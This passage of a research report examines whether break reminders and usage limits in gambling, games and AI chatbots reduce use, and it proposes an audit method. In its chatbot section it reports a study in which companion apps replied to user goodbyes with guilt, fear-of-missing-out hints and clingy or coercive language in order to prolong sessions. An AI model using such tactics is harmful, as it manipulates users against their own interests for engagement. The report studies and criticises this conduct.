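The cause seems to have been irritation more than renewed pleasure. Students who had a break found the interruption more annoying, and this accounted for about 60% of the effect on craving. An urge that comes from irritation should fade once play resumes. At the end of the second round, the type of break had no detectable effect on how much students wanted to continue.

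Blaszczynski and colleagues argue that the craving did carry over, because students who reported more of it after the break were also more eager to continue at the end. But the same correlation would appear if some students liked blackjack more than others.

The experiment also can't show whether a break makes a session longer or shorter, because every student had to play the second round. The students with the strongest cravings said they did not particularly enjoy the game, so they may just have preferred it to reading about Leonardo. Students might have craved the game less if they had been free to do what they liked during the break.

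In *Effect of within-session breaks in play on responsible gambling behaviour*, Parke, Dickinson and colleagues studied 74 regular users of gambling machines playing a card game in a laboratory, according to the review *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*. A three-minute break slowed their betting during a run of losses but did not significantly change how long they persisted.

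### Breaks for real gamblers in Norway

Messages that players can dismiss rarely end a real gambling session. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *The Effect of a Mandatory Play Break on Subsequent Gambling Behavior*, cite a study of about 50,000 online gamblers, some of whom saw a simple pop-up after 1,000 slot games in a row. Fewer than 1% of those who saw it stopped playing. A later version compared the player with other gamblers and recommended setting a limit. It more than doubled the share of sessions that ended, but to less than 2%.

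Norsk Tipping, the Norwegian government's gambling operator, locks players out for 90 seconds after an hour of continuous play. *The effects of a mandatory play break on subsequent gambling* (Auer, Hopfgartner and Griffiths, 2019) examined 7,190 users of Norsk Tipping's gambling machines, comparing sessions that the break interrupted with similar sessions that ended just short of an hour. The break made no significant difference to the length of the next session or the amount staked in it.

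Spending over the next 24 hours was higher after an interrupted session. The researchers attribute this to how keen the players already were rather than to the break backfiring, since someone still playing at 60 minutes is probably keener than someone who chose to leave at 58.

*The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment on Norsk Tipping's website, covering 156,989 breaks among 21,129 players over five weeks. Most players kept the usual 90-second break, while others got breaks of 90 seconds, five minutes or 15 minutes with a logout button. The main outcome was how long players waited to play again after the break.

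| Length of break | Median extra wait | Median total time away | Extra wait in the longest quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | 2.1 minutes | At least 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 6.6 minutes | At least 9 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 21.5 minutes | At least 40 minutes |

Players given longer breaks stayed away longer, and the length of the break made no clear difference to how much they bet in the first hour back. If longer breaks had increased craving, as they did among the students, these players should have come back sooner or bet more. In every group, players typically bet about 20% less in the first hour back than in the hour before the break. This drop is not good evidence that breaks reduce betting, because an unusually intense hour tends to be followed by a calmer one anyway, and there was no group without a break for comparison.

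The experiment measured the gap between sessions and the start of the next one, but not total spending. If a player returns 20 minutes later but plays for as long as they would have anyway, the break has delayed their gambling without reducing it. Norsk Tipping also caps online losses at about $1,000 a month, and its heaviest players tend to reach their limits early in the month. For them, a longer break might only delay the day they reach the cap.

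Adding a logout button to the 90-second break lengthened the wait by 24%, but telling players how much they had bet, won and lost that day made no significant difference.

A follow-up by Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues (2023), *Cooling Off and the Effects of Mandatory Breaks in Online Gambling*, separated players who normally resumed within seconds from those who took longer. The 15-minute break lengthened the wait before resuming almost twentyfold for the faster players and about elevenfold for the others. But the faster players had typically waited only about ten seconds, so their wait rose to little more than three minutes.

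Most of the effect disappeared once everyone returned to the 90-second break. Only players who had received more than nine of the 15-minute breaks still waited noticeably longer, by about 60%. This suggests that a few weeks of longer breaks did not give most people a lasting habit of stopping.

In the follow-up, about 97% of players in every group placed at least one bet in the ten weeks after the experiment, so the longer breaks drove hardly anyone away. But because almost all players met this low threshold for retention, the measure could hardly have shown an improvement even if breaks had caused one.

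### An hour's break at a British casino site

Auer and Griffiths studied a longer break at SkillOnNet, an online gambling company. From 20 August 2021, British players who deposited money for the tenth time in a day had to stop for an hour. The researchers compared the 27 days before the rule with the 27 days after it, looking only at players who reached ten deposits in a day.

| Share of these players who | Before the rule | With the break |
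|---|---|---|
| Deposited again the same day | 73% | 32% |
| Bet again the same day | 99.9% | 55% |
| Deposited the next day | 58% | 59% |
| Bet the next day | 66% | 71% |
| Were still betting about three weeks later | 41.2% | 48.9% |

The break clearly reduced gambling for the rest of the day, far more than a pop-up message does. But each day in this analysis ended at midnight. Someone who made a tenth deposit at 11:15 p.m. would therefore count as having stopped for the day, even if they resumed as soon as the break ended at 12:15 a.m.

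Some of the betting may also have moved to the next day. The break started as soon as the tenth deposit went through, so that money could stay in the player's account until later. This would explain why more players bet the next day while the share making new deposits hardly changed. Adding up players' losses over both days would show how much money the break saved them.

The last row is the most relevant to whether breaks keep customers. Auer and Griffiths swap the two percentages in their discussion and conclude that the break reduced loyalty. The player counts in their results support the opposite conclusion, because 163 of 333 players were still betting after the rule came in, compared with 124 of 301 before it.

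The difference of 7.7 percentage points is only borderline significant, and the true figure could be anywhere from about zero to 15. The two groups also gambled in different months. Their final weeks fell at slightly different points in the month, and the time of month affects how much people gamble. The result is therefore weak evidence that the break helped the company keep players, and it does not show that the break drove them away.

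Auer and Griffiths found no significant change in how much players deposited or bet three weeks later, but their test statistics are about the size you would expect if they compared only the players who were still active. If those players bet the same average amount in both periods, the group with the break would have bet about 19% more per original player, because more of its members were still gambling.

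Another study that Auer and Griffiths cite found that gamblers who set themselves limits were more likely to be playing with the same operator a year later. Cautious players may be more likely to set limits and to stay, so the limits may not have caused the difference. But an operator could reasonably see both results as a sign that it can offer safety tools without losing customers.

### Rest bonuses

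Some video games reward players for taking a break. World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game with a monthly subscription, gives a rest bonus to players who log out in an inn or a city. The bonus builds up while they are away. When they return, they earn double the usual experience points for killing monsters until the bonus runs out. These points raise their character's level.

This makes it easier to stop, because the character gains a bonus overnight. It also gives the player a reason to come back, since the bonus is worth nothing until they use it. Once the bonus runs out, progress drops to half the speed, so that is a natural time to log out and let it build up again. The bonus stops growing after about ten days, so a longer absence earns nothing more.

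The bonus probably leads to shorter sessions on more days, but total playing time could rise, fall or stay the same. A player who switches from three hours on three evenings to an hour and a half on six still plays nine hours a week. That change may be better for the player's sleep, and a subscription business loses no revenue from it. It may also make the game part of a daily routine, which would help retention. No public experiment seems to have tested whether the bonus reduces playing time or keeps subscribers.

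### Lives and energy that refill

In Candy Crush, a puzzle game for phones, players lose a life each time they fail a level. When they run out, they have to wait for more lives or buy them. In other games, each action uses up energy, which also refills over time.

The wait begins right after a failure, when the player probably most wants another try, and the game offers to sell them one. A player who doesn't buy it knows roughly when to come back. If a game stores up to five lives and restores one every half-hour, all five are back after two and a half hours. Waiting longer gains nothing, so a player who wants to use every life has to open the game several times a day. A chatbot that limits messages and then restores the allowance could create a similar routine.

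There is little public evidence on how much these timers increase spending or visits. Blaszczynski and colleagues cite a 2013 *Time* article that partly credited the enforced breaks for the in-app purchases that made Candy Crush profitable. The developer told the magazine that "natural breaks" made the game more balanced and entertaining. Both could be true, but neither statement is experimental evidence. A game company could measure the effect by randomly giving players different waiting times and comparing their spending, daily visits and total time over several months.

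A game that sells extra lives has a different commercial incentive from Norsk Tipping because it makes money directly from players who refuse to wait. Norsk Tipping does not let players pay to skip a break, so it earns nothing from their impatience during the pause. If most of the game's players waited and then moved on to something else, its timer would work better as a wellbeing feature but bring in less money.

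### China's 2019 limit on minors' play

From November 2019, China required all game companies to limit players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays. The companies also had to block these players between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m.

Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming*, looked for an effect in data from Unity, whose software many developers use to build games. The data covered about seven billion hours of play on more than 2.4 billion player profiles, from 11 weeks before the rule to 11 weeks after it. They defined heavy play as more than four hours a day, six days a week.

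Heavy play rose slightly, from 0.77% to 0.88% of profiles in an average week, and average playing time rose from 1.64 to 1.76 hours a week. Heavy play rose by more in several countries without the rule, including Belgium, Poland and Sweden, so Zendle and colleagues conclude that the most plausible explanation is that the policy was ineffective, not that it backfired.

The data can't strongly support that conclusion because they don't include players' ages. Tencent, a large Chinese game company, reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of playing time on its games in September 2020. If the share was similar in Unity's data, a rule that stopped minors from playing altogether would have cut average playing time by 6.4%. The average rose by about 7%, so ordinary changes in adults' play could have hidden the effect of even a completely successful rule. Tencent's figure dates from after the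 rule began, so minors' share may have been larger beforehand.

Zendle and colleagues had also decided in advance that a change in the odds of heavy play would matter in practice only if it was at least twofold. The rule could have halved heavy play only if minors made up about half of all heavy players. The twofold threshold was too demanding for a rule that affected a small minority of players, though it is a sensible way to ignore trivial changes in a huge dataset.

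The researchers acknowledge that Unity's data lack players' ages and come mainly from small companies' games. These companies may have enforced the rule less strictly than Tencent, and some teenagers may have moved to their games for that reason. The data also included more profiles than there are people in China, so many players must have had several. Someone who played six hours a day across three profiles might not have counted as a heavy player on any of them.

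### The stricter rule of 2021

In September 2021, China cut the allowance to one hour, from 8 to 9 p.m., on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Zendle and colleagues checked this rule too and again found no fall, but they still could not separate minors from adults.

A survey that records age allows a better comparison. Researchers call the method difference-in-differences, and it subtracts the change in a group that the rule does not cover:

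effect of the rule = change among minors − change among adults

If minors' daily gaming fell from 90 minutes to 60, the estimated effect of the rule from a before-and-after comparison would be 30 minutes. If adults' gaming fell from 90 minutes to 80 over the same period, subtracting that 10-minute drop would lower the estimate to 20 minutes. This is valid only if both groups' gaming would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

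Wang (2026), in *Restricting Video Games in China*, applied it to a national survey and found that the rule sharply reduced minors' gaming and internet use, although compliance was incomplete. In the working-paper version, Wang compares 16- and 17-year-olds with 18- and 19-year-olds in 2020 and 2022. Among high-school students, these were the estimated effects:

| Outcome | Level before the rule | Estimated effect |
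|---|---|---|
| Time on the internet | 259 minutes a day | 56 minutes less |
| Share who played any games | 58% | 10 to 11 percentage points lower |
| Share who played every day | 24% | 8 to 9 percentage points lower |

The 56 minutes seems too large to be the direct effect of less gaming. Wang calculates that full compliance would have cut a typical student's gaming from about 74 minutes a day to 26, a fall of 48 minutes, but about a third of minors reportedly used a parent's account to get round the rule. Students who gamed less may also have spent less time on other things online, or some students may have been reluctant to admit to banned play in a survey. Chance could also explain some of the gap.

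Most of the comparison group, 18- and 19-year-olds still at school, were in their final year, so exam pressure may have affected them differently. They may also have played less because their younger friends could no longer join them, which would make the rule look less effective than it was.

Wang found no detectable improvement in study time, grades or physical health, and some signs of worse mental wellbeing. So even a rule that reduces use may not bring the benefits its supporters expect from the freed time.

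Some of that time may have gone to other apps. Using estimated downloads and revenue for iPhone apps, Wang finds in *Restricting Minors' Online Gaming* that gaming apps declined after the rule while social media and e-book apps grew. These figures cover users of all ages and don't measure time spent, so they are weak evidence of what teenagers did. If the survey is right that minors' total internet use fell, the time can't all have gone to other apps.

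Official claims about the rule were much stronger. According to The China Project's *China declares underage gaming ban effective* (2022), an industry body affiliated with the games regulator announced that minors' gaming addiction had been "basically resolved". Part of its evidence was that more than 75% of young gamers now played for less than three hours a week. Wang's working paper puts the share before the rule at almost 68%, so the rise was about eight percentage points, and most of the 75% were already playing that little. Roughly a quarter still played for at least three hours a week, the most that the rule allows in a week without a public holiday.

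## Break reminders in AI chatbots

Gambling operators and game companies can lock people out, but most chatbot companies have so far only suggested that people stop. There is even less public evidence about whether people follow these suggestions than there is about the effects of limits in gambling and games.

### What ChatGPT and Character.AI show

OpenAI announced break reminders for ChatGPT in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (4 August 2025). During long sessions, OpenAI uses a pop-up to tell users "You've been chatting a while" and ask whether this is a good time for a break. The pop-up has two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI does not say how long a session must be to trigger it, and planned to keep adjusting when and how the reminders appear. All users get the reminders, according to OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, whereas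 Instagram users had to find a setting to get Take a Break.

Neither button is labelled as a way to leave. In the tests of one sec, an explicit option to leave reduced viewing the most, and "This was helpful" is at best a vague version of that option. Someone might press it because they are leaving, because they liked the answer or because the box is in the way, so OpenAI could not count those presses as breaks.

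Character.AI lets people talk to fictional characters, many of them created by other users. Its reminder appears after an hour-long session, and in late 2024 users could dismiss it by clicking a box, according to Axios' *Character.AI releases new safety features amid second lawsuit* (2024). The message asks whether the user wants to keep going, according to TechRadar's *Character.AI institutes new safety measures for AI chatbot conversations*. The company told Axios that teenagers would "eventually" be unable to dismiss the reminder.

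Ten months later, Character.AI went much further. Fortune (2025) reported that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s by 25 November 2025. Until then, it would limit them to two hours a day and gradually lower that limit. eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, also lists a two-hour daily limit in its description of the teenage version. Teenagers can still use the app to make videos, stories and streams with the characters, so some of the time they spent chatting may have moved to other parts of the app. Character.AI could check this in its own records.

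Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, has break reminders that are off by default. Anthropic's *Set break reminders and quiet hours* explains that users choose how much time they can spend in a day before a reminder appears, and can then stop using Claude or snooze or dismiss the reminder. Like Instagram's daily limit, the feature counts the whole day's use. Because users have to turn it on, uptake may be as low as it was for Instagram's Take a Break.

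None of the three companies appears to have published the effect of its reminders on session length, return visits or total time. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* lists the reminders among the company's safety changes, which confirms only that they exist. There is also little independent evidence. *Safety Nudges* (2026) describes a test of messages that warn chatbot users about risks. Use is logged for one week, and the messages are switched on for the next. In a questionnaire, people report whether they used chatbots more, less or about the same in the second week. Their answers depend on memory, and a busy second week could change use by more than the messages did.

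### What OpenAI counts as success

OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came for, and that less time in the product is often a sign that the product worked. It also pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and hopes that those who find ChatGPT helpful will subscribe "for the long haul".

These measures suit a subscription business, for the reasons given in the first section, but a reminder could do well on them and still increase use. Suppose someone uses ChatGPT for 20 minutes a day on 10 days a month, or 200 minutes in all. If the reminder shortens each visit to 17 minutes but the person visits on 12 days, total use rises to 204 minutes.

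OpenAI treats return visits as evidence of usefulness, and often they will be. People also return out of habit or loneliness, and an active day counts the same whatever the reason. OpenAI does not explain in the announcement how it weighs return visits against its other measures when it decides whether to release a change.

### A product that can ask people to stay

A chatbot can reply to what a user types after a break reminder, whereas Instagram can only show more posts once the reminder is closed. If the user writes that they should probably go to bed, the chatbot might wish them good night or offer one more idea. The reminder and the reply can come from different parts of the product, so a careful team could build the reminder without checking how the chatbot replies.

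*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) studied how chatbots reply when users say goodbye. It first measured how often users do so, using a list of 60 common phrases. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an old general chatbot, and in about 12% in each of two newer datasets. The figure passed 50% in the longest conversations, so the people most likely to see a break reminder are also the most likely to say goodbye.

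The researchers then tested six companion apps, 200 times each. In each test, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a stock goodbye and recorded the app's reply. Two coders judged 59% of the replies from PolyBuzz to be manipulative, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.AI and 13.5% from Chai. They found none from Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation.

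The 37.4% average covers the first five apps, or 374 of 1,000 replies. The paper's abstract applies it to all 1,200 and calls them "real farewells", but including Flourish lowers the figure to 31%, and none of the farewells came from human users. The audit is still good evidence of what these apps produced at the time, but it does not cover ChatGPT or other general assistants.

De Freitas and colleagues conclude that some platforms "actively exploit" the moment of farewell, but the replies alone can't establish intent. On Character.AI, PolyBuzz and Talkie, the researchers picked popular characters at random, and a vampire's possessive replies may be due to the person who wrote the character. A language model could also produce clingy dialogue because it learned from fiction. The comparison with Flourish is a better reason to hold the other companies responsible, because it shows that a company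 can avoid such replies.

### How long people stayed after saying goodbye

De Freitas and colleagues measured the effect on people in an experiment with 1,161 American adults. Each spent 15 minutes with a purpose-built chatbot, then had to send a goodbye message. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random. People could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

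| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Average time after the reply | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Hint that the user will miss something | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Language of physical restraint | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Pressure to answer a question | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Complaint that the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
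| Suggestion that leaving will hurt the chatbot | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Carrying on as if there had been no goodbye | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

(The audit shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used several tactics.)

The paper's headline result is that manipulative replies raised engagement by up to 14 times. This seems to refer to the number of messages, since the most effective reply, the hint, increased time only about sixfold. The hint kept people for an extra 82 seconds, or 9% of a 15-minute session. If 12% to 23% of conversations contain a goodbye, using the hint at every goodbye would add 10 to 19 seconds to the average conversation.

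Curiosity explained much of the hint's effect, while enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. Anger led people to send more messages but not to stay longer. Among 250 people who wrote back after a manipulative reply, 75% repeated that they were leaving and 43% were polite about it. When the chatbot pretended to grab one person by the arm, they offered to talk again after 8 p.m.

The result could be higher or lower in ordinary use than in the experiment. Participants said goodbye because the researchers told them to, so some may not have wanted to leave. But none of them had a long relationship with the chatbot, and guilt might work better on someone who had talked to it every night for a year.

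It also measured only the rest of one session. In a later experiment, the same tactics made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, and needy and coercive replies had the largest effect. Stated intentions are weak evidence of behavior, but these suggest that such replies could lengthen sessions while reducing retention, the reverse of what a break reminder might do. In the invented app from the first section, a fall in monthly retention of less than half a percentage point would, over a year, cancel the gain from an extra 10 to 19 seconds per 15-minute conversation. A company that tested such replies for two weeks could measure the longer sessions but end the test before the fall in retention showed up.

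### What California requires

California's SB 243, an early attempt to regulate companion chatbots, requires a notice at least every three hours of continuing interaction when the company knows the user is a minor (LegiScan, *Bill Text*). The notice must remind the user to take a break and state that the chatbot is not human. It must be on by default, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee.

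A child who chats for two and three-quarter hours without stopping, or for half an hour six times a day, might never see a reminder that appears after three hours of continuous use. By comparison, Meta's settlement requires a pause after 15 minutes.

A stricter law, SB 1119, also known as Adam's Law, became law on 10 September 2026, according to CalMatters (2026). The full text in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) sets these defaults for users under 18 from 1 July 2027:

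- one hour in a single continuous session
- two hours a day across all the companion chatbots that a company controls
- no push notifications
- no use of past conversations in new ones, with some exceptions for those aged 16 and over

Only a parent can change these settings, and they stay as they are if no parent has linked an account. That makes them harder to bypass than TikTok's limit. A company that doesn't determine users' ages must apply the protections to everyone. A definition elsewhere in California's code determines whether a general assistant such as ChatGPT counts as a companion chatbot.

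The session limit may be weaker than it sounds, because the law does not define a session or say how long a child must stay away before starting another. If a one-minute pause is enough, a child could use both hours almost without a break. A very short pause might even make some children more eager to continue, as the enforced breaks did for students playing blackjack.

SB 1119 also requires "usage reminders" but does not specify how often they must appear. It deletes SB 243's duties towards minors, including the three-hour reminder. Most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them, and SB 1119 sets no later date for the deletion. California may therefore have no break-reminder requirement for the first half of 2027, unless another law fills the gap.

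The law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from discouraging a child from taking breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently. A company could therefore break the law if its chatbot followed a compliant reminder with a plea to stay. The law also bars expressions of romantic interest and claims that the chatbot has emotions, which would rule out many of the replies in the goodbye study.

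The first independent audits are due by 1 January 2029, or before launch for later products, and then every two years. Companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt until 2032. An auditor must report whether the company has set up and followed policies that comply with the law, and document the tests of whether its measures against "covered harm" work.

The text does not require auditors to measure use. "Covered harm" includes severe psychological harm and foreseeable physical or financial harm, but not heavy use in itself. As with Meta's settlement, an audit could confirm that the limit works as built without showing how much it reduces use. Companies must also test the design of safety features by checking whether children and parents can find and use them. The public will see only a high-level summary of each audit.

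Twelve states now have companion chatbot laws, nine of which take effect in 2027 (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Ten of the twelve add protections for minors. These generally include tools for parents to manage screen time and curbs on designs that maximise engagement, such as points for continued use.

### Why messages and minutes can mislead

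Making a chatbot harder to use can increase the time people spend on it. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, Chen and Gero (2026) asked 24 people to write short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot and with six versions that added friction to each exchange. One version required prompts of at least 20 words, another hid each answer after 15 seconds, and a third gave only one sentence at a time.

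All six made the task take longer. It took an average of 3.2 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and 6.6 minutes with the 20-word minimum. People sent an average of 2.1 messages to the ordinary chatbot and 6.0 to the one that answered in single sentences, because they had to ask for each part of the paragraph separately. A company that counted minutes or messages would record this as a large rise in engagement. Some people also got around the rules, for example by padding a short prompt with repeated letters.

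Chen and Gero's study was not designed to reduce use. It can't show whether friction drives people away, because participants had to finish every paragraph and couldn't return another day. It shows why a test should record how many tasks people complete as well as how long they spend. Agents create the reverse problem because they carry out tasks while the user is elsewhere. Someone could hand over far more of their work to ChatGPT while spending fewer minutes in it.

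A much larger study, *Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026), measured what people did within a session and whether they came back. It analysed 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots. Harder questions take longer to answer, so simply comparing fast and slow answers would be misleading. The study therefore used slowdowns caused by congestion. If a model was unusually slow for other visitors on a particular day, it was probably slow for any given visitor too, for reasons unrelated to the question.

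Visitors asked a second question in 23.1% of conversations. Doubling the time the first answers took lowered that share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations, so a few extra seconds made little difference. Doubling the wait had no clear effect on whether visitors returned on another day within a week. The congestion estimate was a fall of 0.4 points, with a margin of error from a fall of about 1.1 to a rise of about 0.3.

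Delays may still affect whether people return. The website needs no account, so someone who came back on another device could look like a new visitor, and a week is a short follow-up. A person may also stop after one answer because it was all they needed. But Chen and colleagues would have learned much less if they had combined the two outcomes into one engagement score.

They also found that people's ratings can change when their use does not. The website randomly showed some visitors a stored answer all at once instead of word by word. This lowered the answer's chance of winning a decisive vote by about 26 percentage points, but visitors were about as likely to ask a second question. Surveys of whether people like a break reminder therefore can't replace usage data.

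### Separating sessions from returns

A test of a chatbot reminder needs a rule for when a session ends, because people often leave a chat open while they read, cook or write. Suppose someone sends messages at 8:00, 8:05, 8:25 and 8:30. If a gap of more than 15 minutes ends a session, this person had two five-minute sessions. If the cutoff is 30 minutes, they had one 30-minute session. A reminder that caused the 20-minute gap would look effective with the 15-minute cutoff and useless with the 30-minute one. The company should choose the cutoff before the test and also publish the results under at least one other.

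The company should randomly assign whole accounts to a group and keep each person in the same group. If it randomized each session instead, the same person might see the reminder on Monday but not on Tuesday, and nobody could tell which day's session had affected whether they came back on Friday.

The software should record when the reminder would have appeared for the group that doesn't get it. Both groups have the same experience until the first reminder is due, so the company can fairly compare what people do in the next ten minutes. The comparison is less reliable for later reminders, because the first one may have changed who is still chatting.

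The company would then report four results for each group:

- the share of people who stop within ten minutes of the first reminder, and how many of them are back within the hour
- total minutes for the rest of that day
- the share who return in the following week, month and six months, and on how many days
- total time over the whole period, counting people who have left as zero

Where the law requires a reminder, the company can't withhold it from minors. It could still compare a reminder every hour with one every three hours, since SB 243 sets only a minimum frequency.

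### Scoring the replies after a reminder

The same test can show whether the chatbot's replies undo the reminder. The company would score the first reply after the reminder, and the reply to any message in the next ten minutes that mentions leaving. A list of phrases like the one in the goodbye study could find most of those messages. A simple scale would be enough:

| Score | What the reply does |
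|---|---|
| 0 | Supports the break, for instance by saying that the user can pick this up tomorrow |
| 1 | Answers the message and stops |
| 2 | Offers another task or asks a new question |
| 3 | Uses one of the six tactics from the goodbye study |

Two people should score each reply without knowing which group it came from, and the company should publish how often the two scorers agreed. A score of 2 is not always a fault, because someone halfway through a tax form may want the next step. The scale shouldn't apply when a person is in distress, because a reply that sends them away to take a break could be dangerous.

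The scores are easy to misread because people who leave at once get no reply to score. Suppose 1,000 people in each group reach the point where the first reminder is due. Without the reminder, 900 write another message and 270 of them (30%) get a reply that scores 2 or 3. With it, only 700 write again and 245 of them (35%) get such a reply. The chatbot asked fewer people to stay when there was a reminder, but the higher percentage makes it seem pushier. The company should divide by everyone who reached that point, which gives 27% without the reminder and 24.5% with it.

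Even good scores don't show that the replies keep people chatting. Those who ask open-ended questions may get more offers of help and would have stayed longer anyway. To find out, the company could also randomly give half of each group a version of the chatbot that does not invite people to continue after the reminder, or after the moment when it would have appeared. These invented results show what the four groups could reveal:

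| Reminder | Replies | Minutes until the session ends | Active days in the next 30 | Minutes per active day | Total minutes in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Ordinary | 25 | 15 | 40 | 600 |
| Yes | Ordinary | 22 | 16 | 39 | 624 |
| No | No invitations | 20 | 15 | 36 | 540 |
| Yes | No invitations | 12 | 16 | 33 | 528 |

With ordinary replies, the reminder shortens the session by three minutes but raises the month's use by 4%, because people come back on more days. When the replies contain no invitations, the same reminder shortens the session by eight minutes and lowers the month's use by 2%. A company that tested only the reminder would miss the largest reduction, which comes from removing the invitations and cuts use by 10% even when nobody sees a reminder.

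Outsiders can't assign users to groups, but they can score a chatbot's replies. They could open test accounts, keep a scripted conversation going until the reminder appears, send the same message each time and record the reply. With 200 conversations per app, as in the goodbye study, a share of around 26% has a margin of error of about six percentage points. Flourish's zero out of 200 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%. Character.AI's reminder takes an hour to appear, so 200 conversations would take 200 hours of chatting, though a script could do most of it.

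## What the cases share, and an audit procedure

In most of the eight cases, the result that became public does not show whether the feature reduces use. The table compares that result with the one that would show this, using one main feature from each case.

| Feature | Default or opt-in | Friction | Outcome reported | Outcome needed | Length of test | Who measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
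| Fewer Facebook notifications | Facebook decided | None | Use lower at first, higher after a year | Total minutes over the whole year | One year | Facebook |
| TikTok's 60-minute limit | On for under-18s | Low (passcode) | About 1.5 minutes a day less | Total time over a year, counting leavers as zero | Not published | TikTok |
| Instagram's Take a Break | Opt-in at launch | Low | Over 90% of teenagers who set it kept it | Total time across all teenagers | No test of time published | Meta |
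| Two-hour limit in the Meta settlement | On for under-18s; only a parent can lift it | High | None yet | Total time, including teenagers whose parents lift the limit | Five years of audits | Independent auditor |
| Self-set limits in the American trial | Offered in a guided set-up | From none to a full block | 22 minutes a day less on six apps | Total time on all devices, for longer | 12 weeks | Economists |
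| Six-second wait in the Danish trial of one sec | On for volunteers | Moderate | 36% less time | Difference from a group with no pop-up | Four weeks | Danish regulator |
| Norsk Tipping's 15-minute break | Compulsory | High | Longer wait before playing again | Total play and spending | Five weeks | Researchers with the operator's data |
| ChatGPT's break reminder | On for everyone | Low | None | Total time and return visits over months | None published | Nobody, publicly |

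No published test of these reminders or limits lasted a year and counted the people who left. So these cases can't show whether such features keep people from leaving, which is the main way a feature sincerely meant to reduce use could increase it. Only Facebook's test ran long enough, but it tested notifications, not reminders or limits.

The cases differ most in how much use fell. The two large reductions in minutes came from software that outsiders controlled. TikTok's limit, the only feature in a company's own app with a published figure, barely changed use. Commercial incentives may explain part of this difference, but the outside trials also used stronger friction and recruited volunteers, so we can't tell from the table how much is due to incentives.

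### An audit in eight steps

A company, a regulator or a court-appointed auditor could follow this procedure. The first four steps come before anyone sees a result.

1. Write down the claim. "Helps teenagers manage their time" is too vague to fail a test. A testable version would be that switching on the reminder for all users aged 13 to 17 will cut their average time in the app by at least five minutes a day over the next year.

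2. Make total time per person assigned the main outcome. Openings, sessions and survey answers can go in the report too, but a company that checks twenty unrelated measures of a useless feature can expect one to look significant by chance. The Meta settlement already uses minutes for another purpose. A new app can count as a rival to Meta only if it has at least five million teenage users and holds users for at least 30 minutes a day over four months, according to Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*. A target for teenagers' own minutes would have been no harder to write.

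3. Assign people by chance, or keep a holdout. If a company has already launched the feature for everyone, it can still withhold it from a random share of new users. Where a law or court order requires the feature, the auditor can compare two permitted versions or stagger the start.

4. Follow everyone for at least a year. In the invented app from the first section, the reminder did not raise cumulative use until month nine. The auditor should set the reporting date in advance, and keep both groups running after it if the gap between them is still narrowing.

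5. Measure substitution. A company's records cover its other apps and, with some work, second accounts. For everything else, the auditor needs a random sample from each group to share the screen time records on their phones.

6. Report adoption and friction. For friction, the company can count the taps it takes to get past the feature and the people who do so within a few seconds. Mosseri objected in court to a lawyer's emphasis on low usage numbers, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Instagram chief takes the stand in a trial pitting Meta against states* (2026) reports. To meet that objection, the company should publish the effect per user beside the adoption rate.

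7. Examine heavy users separately, and define them by their use before the test. If the heaviest 10% of users account for 40% of all minutes, a feature that cuts their time by a quarter and changes nothing for anyone else lowers the average by 10%. A 10% cut by every user would produce the same average but do much less for the people who most need help.

8. Publish the result, whatever it is. The company should register the test publicly before it starts, so that people notice if no result appears, then give the size of each group, both averages and the margin of error.

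The Meta settlement may fall short on the last step. Its auditor can see raw data and internal communications, and Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness the auditor finds. But the auditor's other recommendations are not binding, and Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit, told Bansal and Hendrix that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential. Meta could therefore fix a problem without parents learning how many minutes the limit saves.

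### How many people the test needs

The size of the test depends on how much use varies from person to person and how small a fall the auditor wants to be able to detect:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² ÷ fall²

SD is the standard deviation of daily minutes. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% test, which has a 5% chance of finding a difference when the feature does nothing. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real. With an assumed standard deviation of 90 minutes, the top of the fraction is 2 × 7.84 × 8,100, or about 127,000. Dividing by the square of the fall gives these group sizes:

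| What the test should detect | Fall in average minutes a day | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-in reminder that 1.8% adopt, saving each of them 10 minutes | 0.18 | 3.9 million |
| The fall TikTok measured | 1.5 | 56,500 |
| The five-minute claim in step 1 | 5 | 5,100 |
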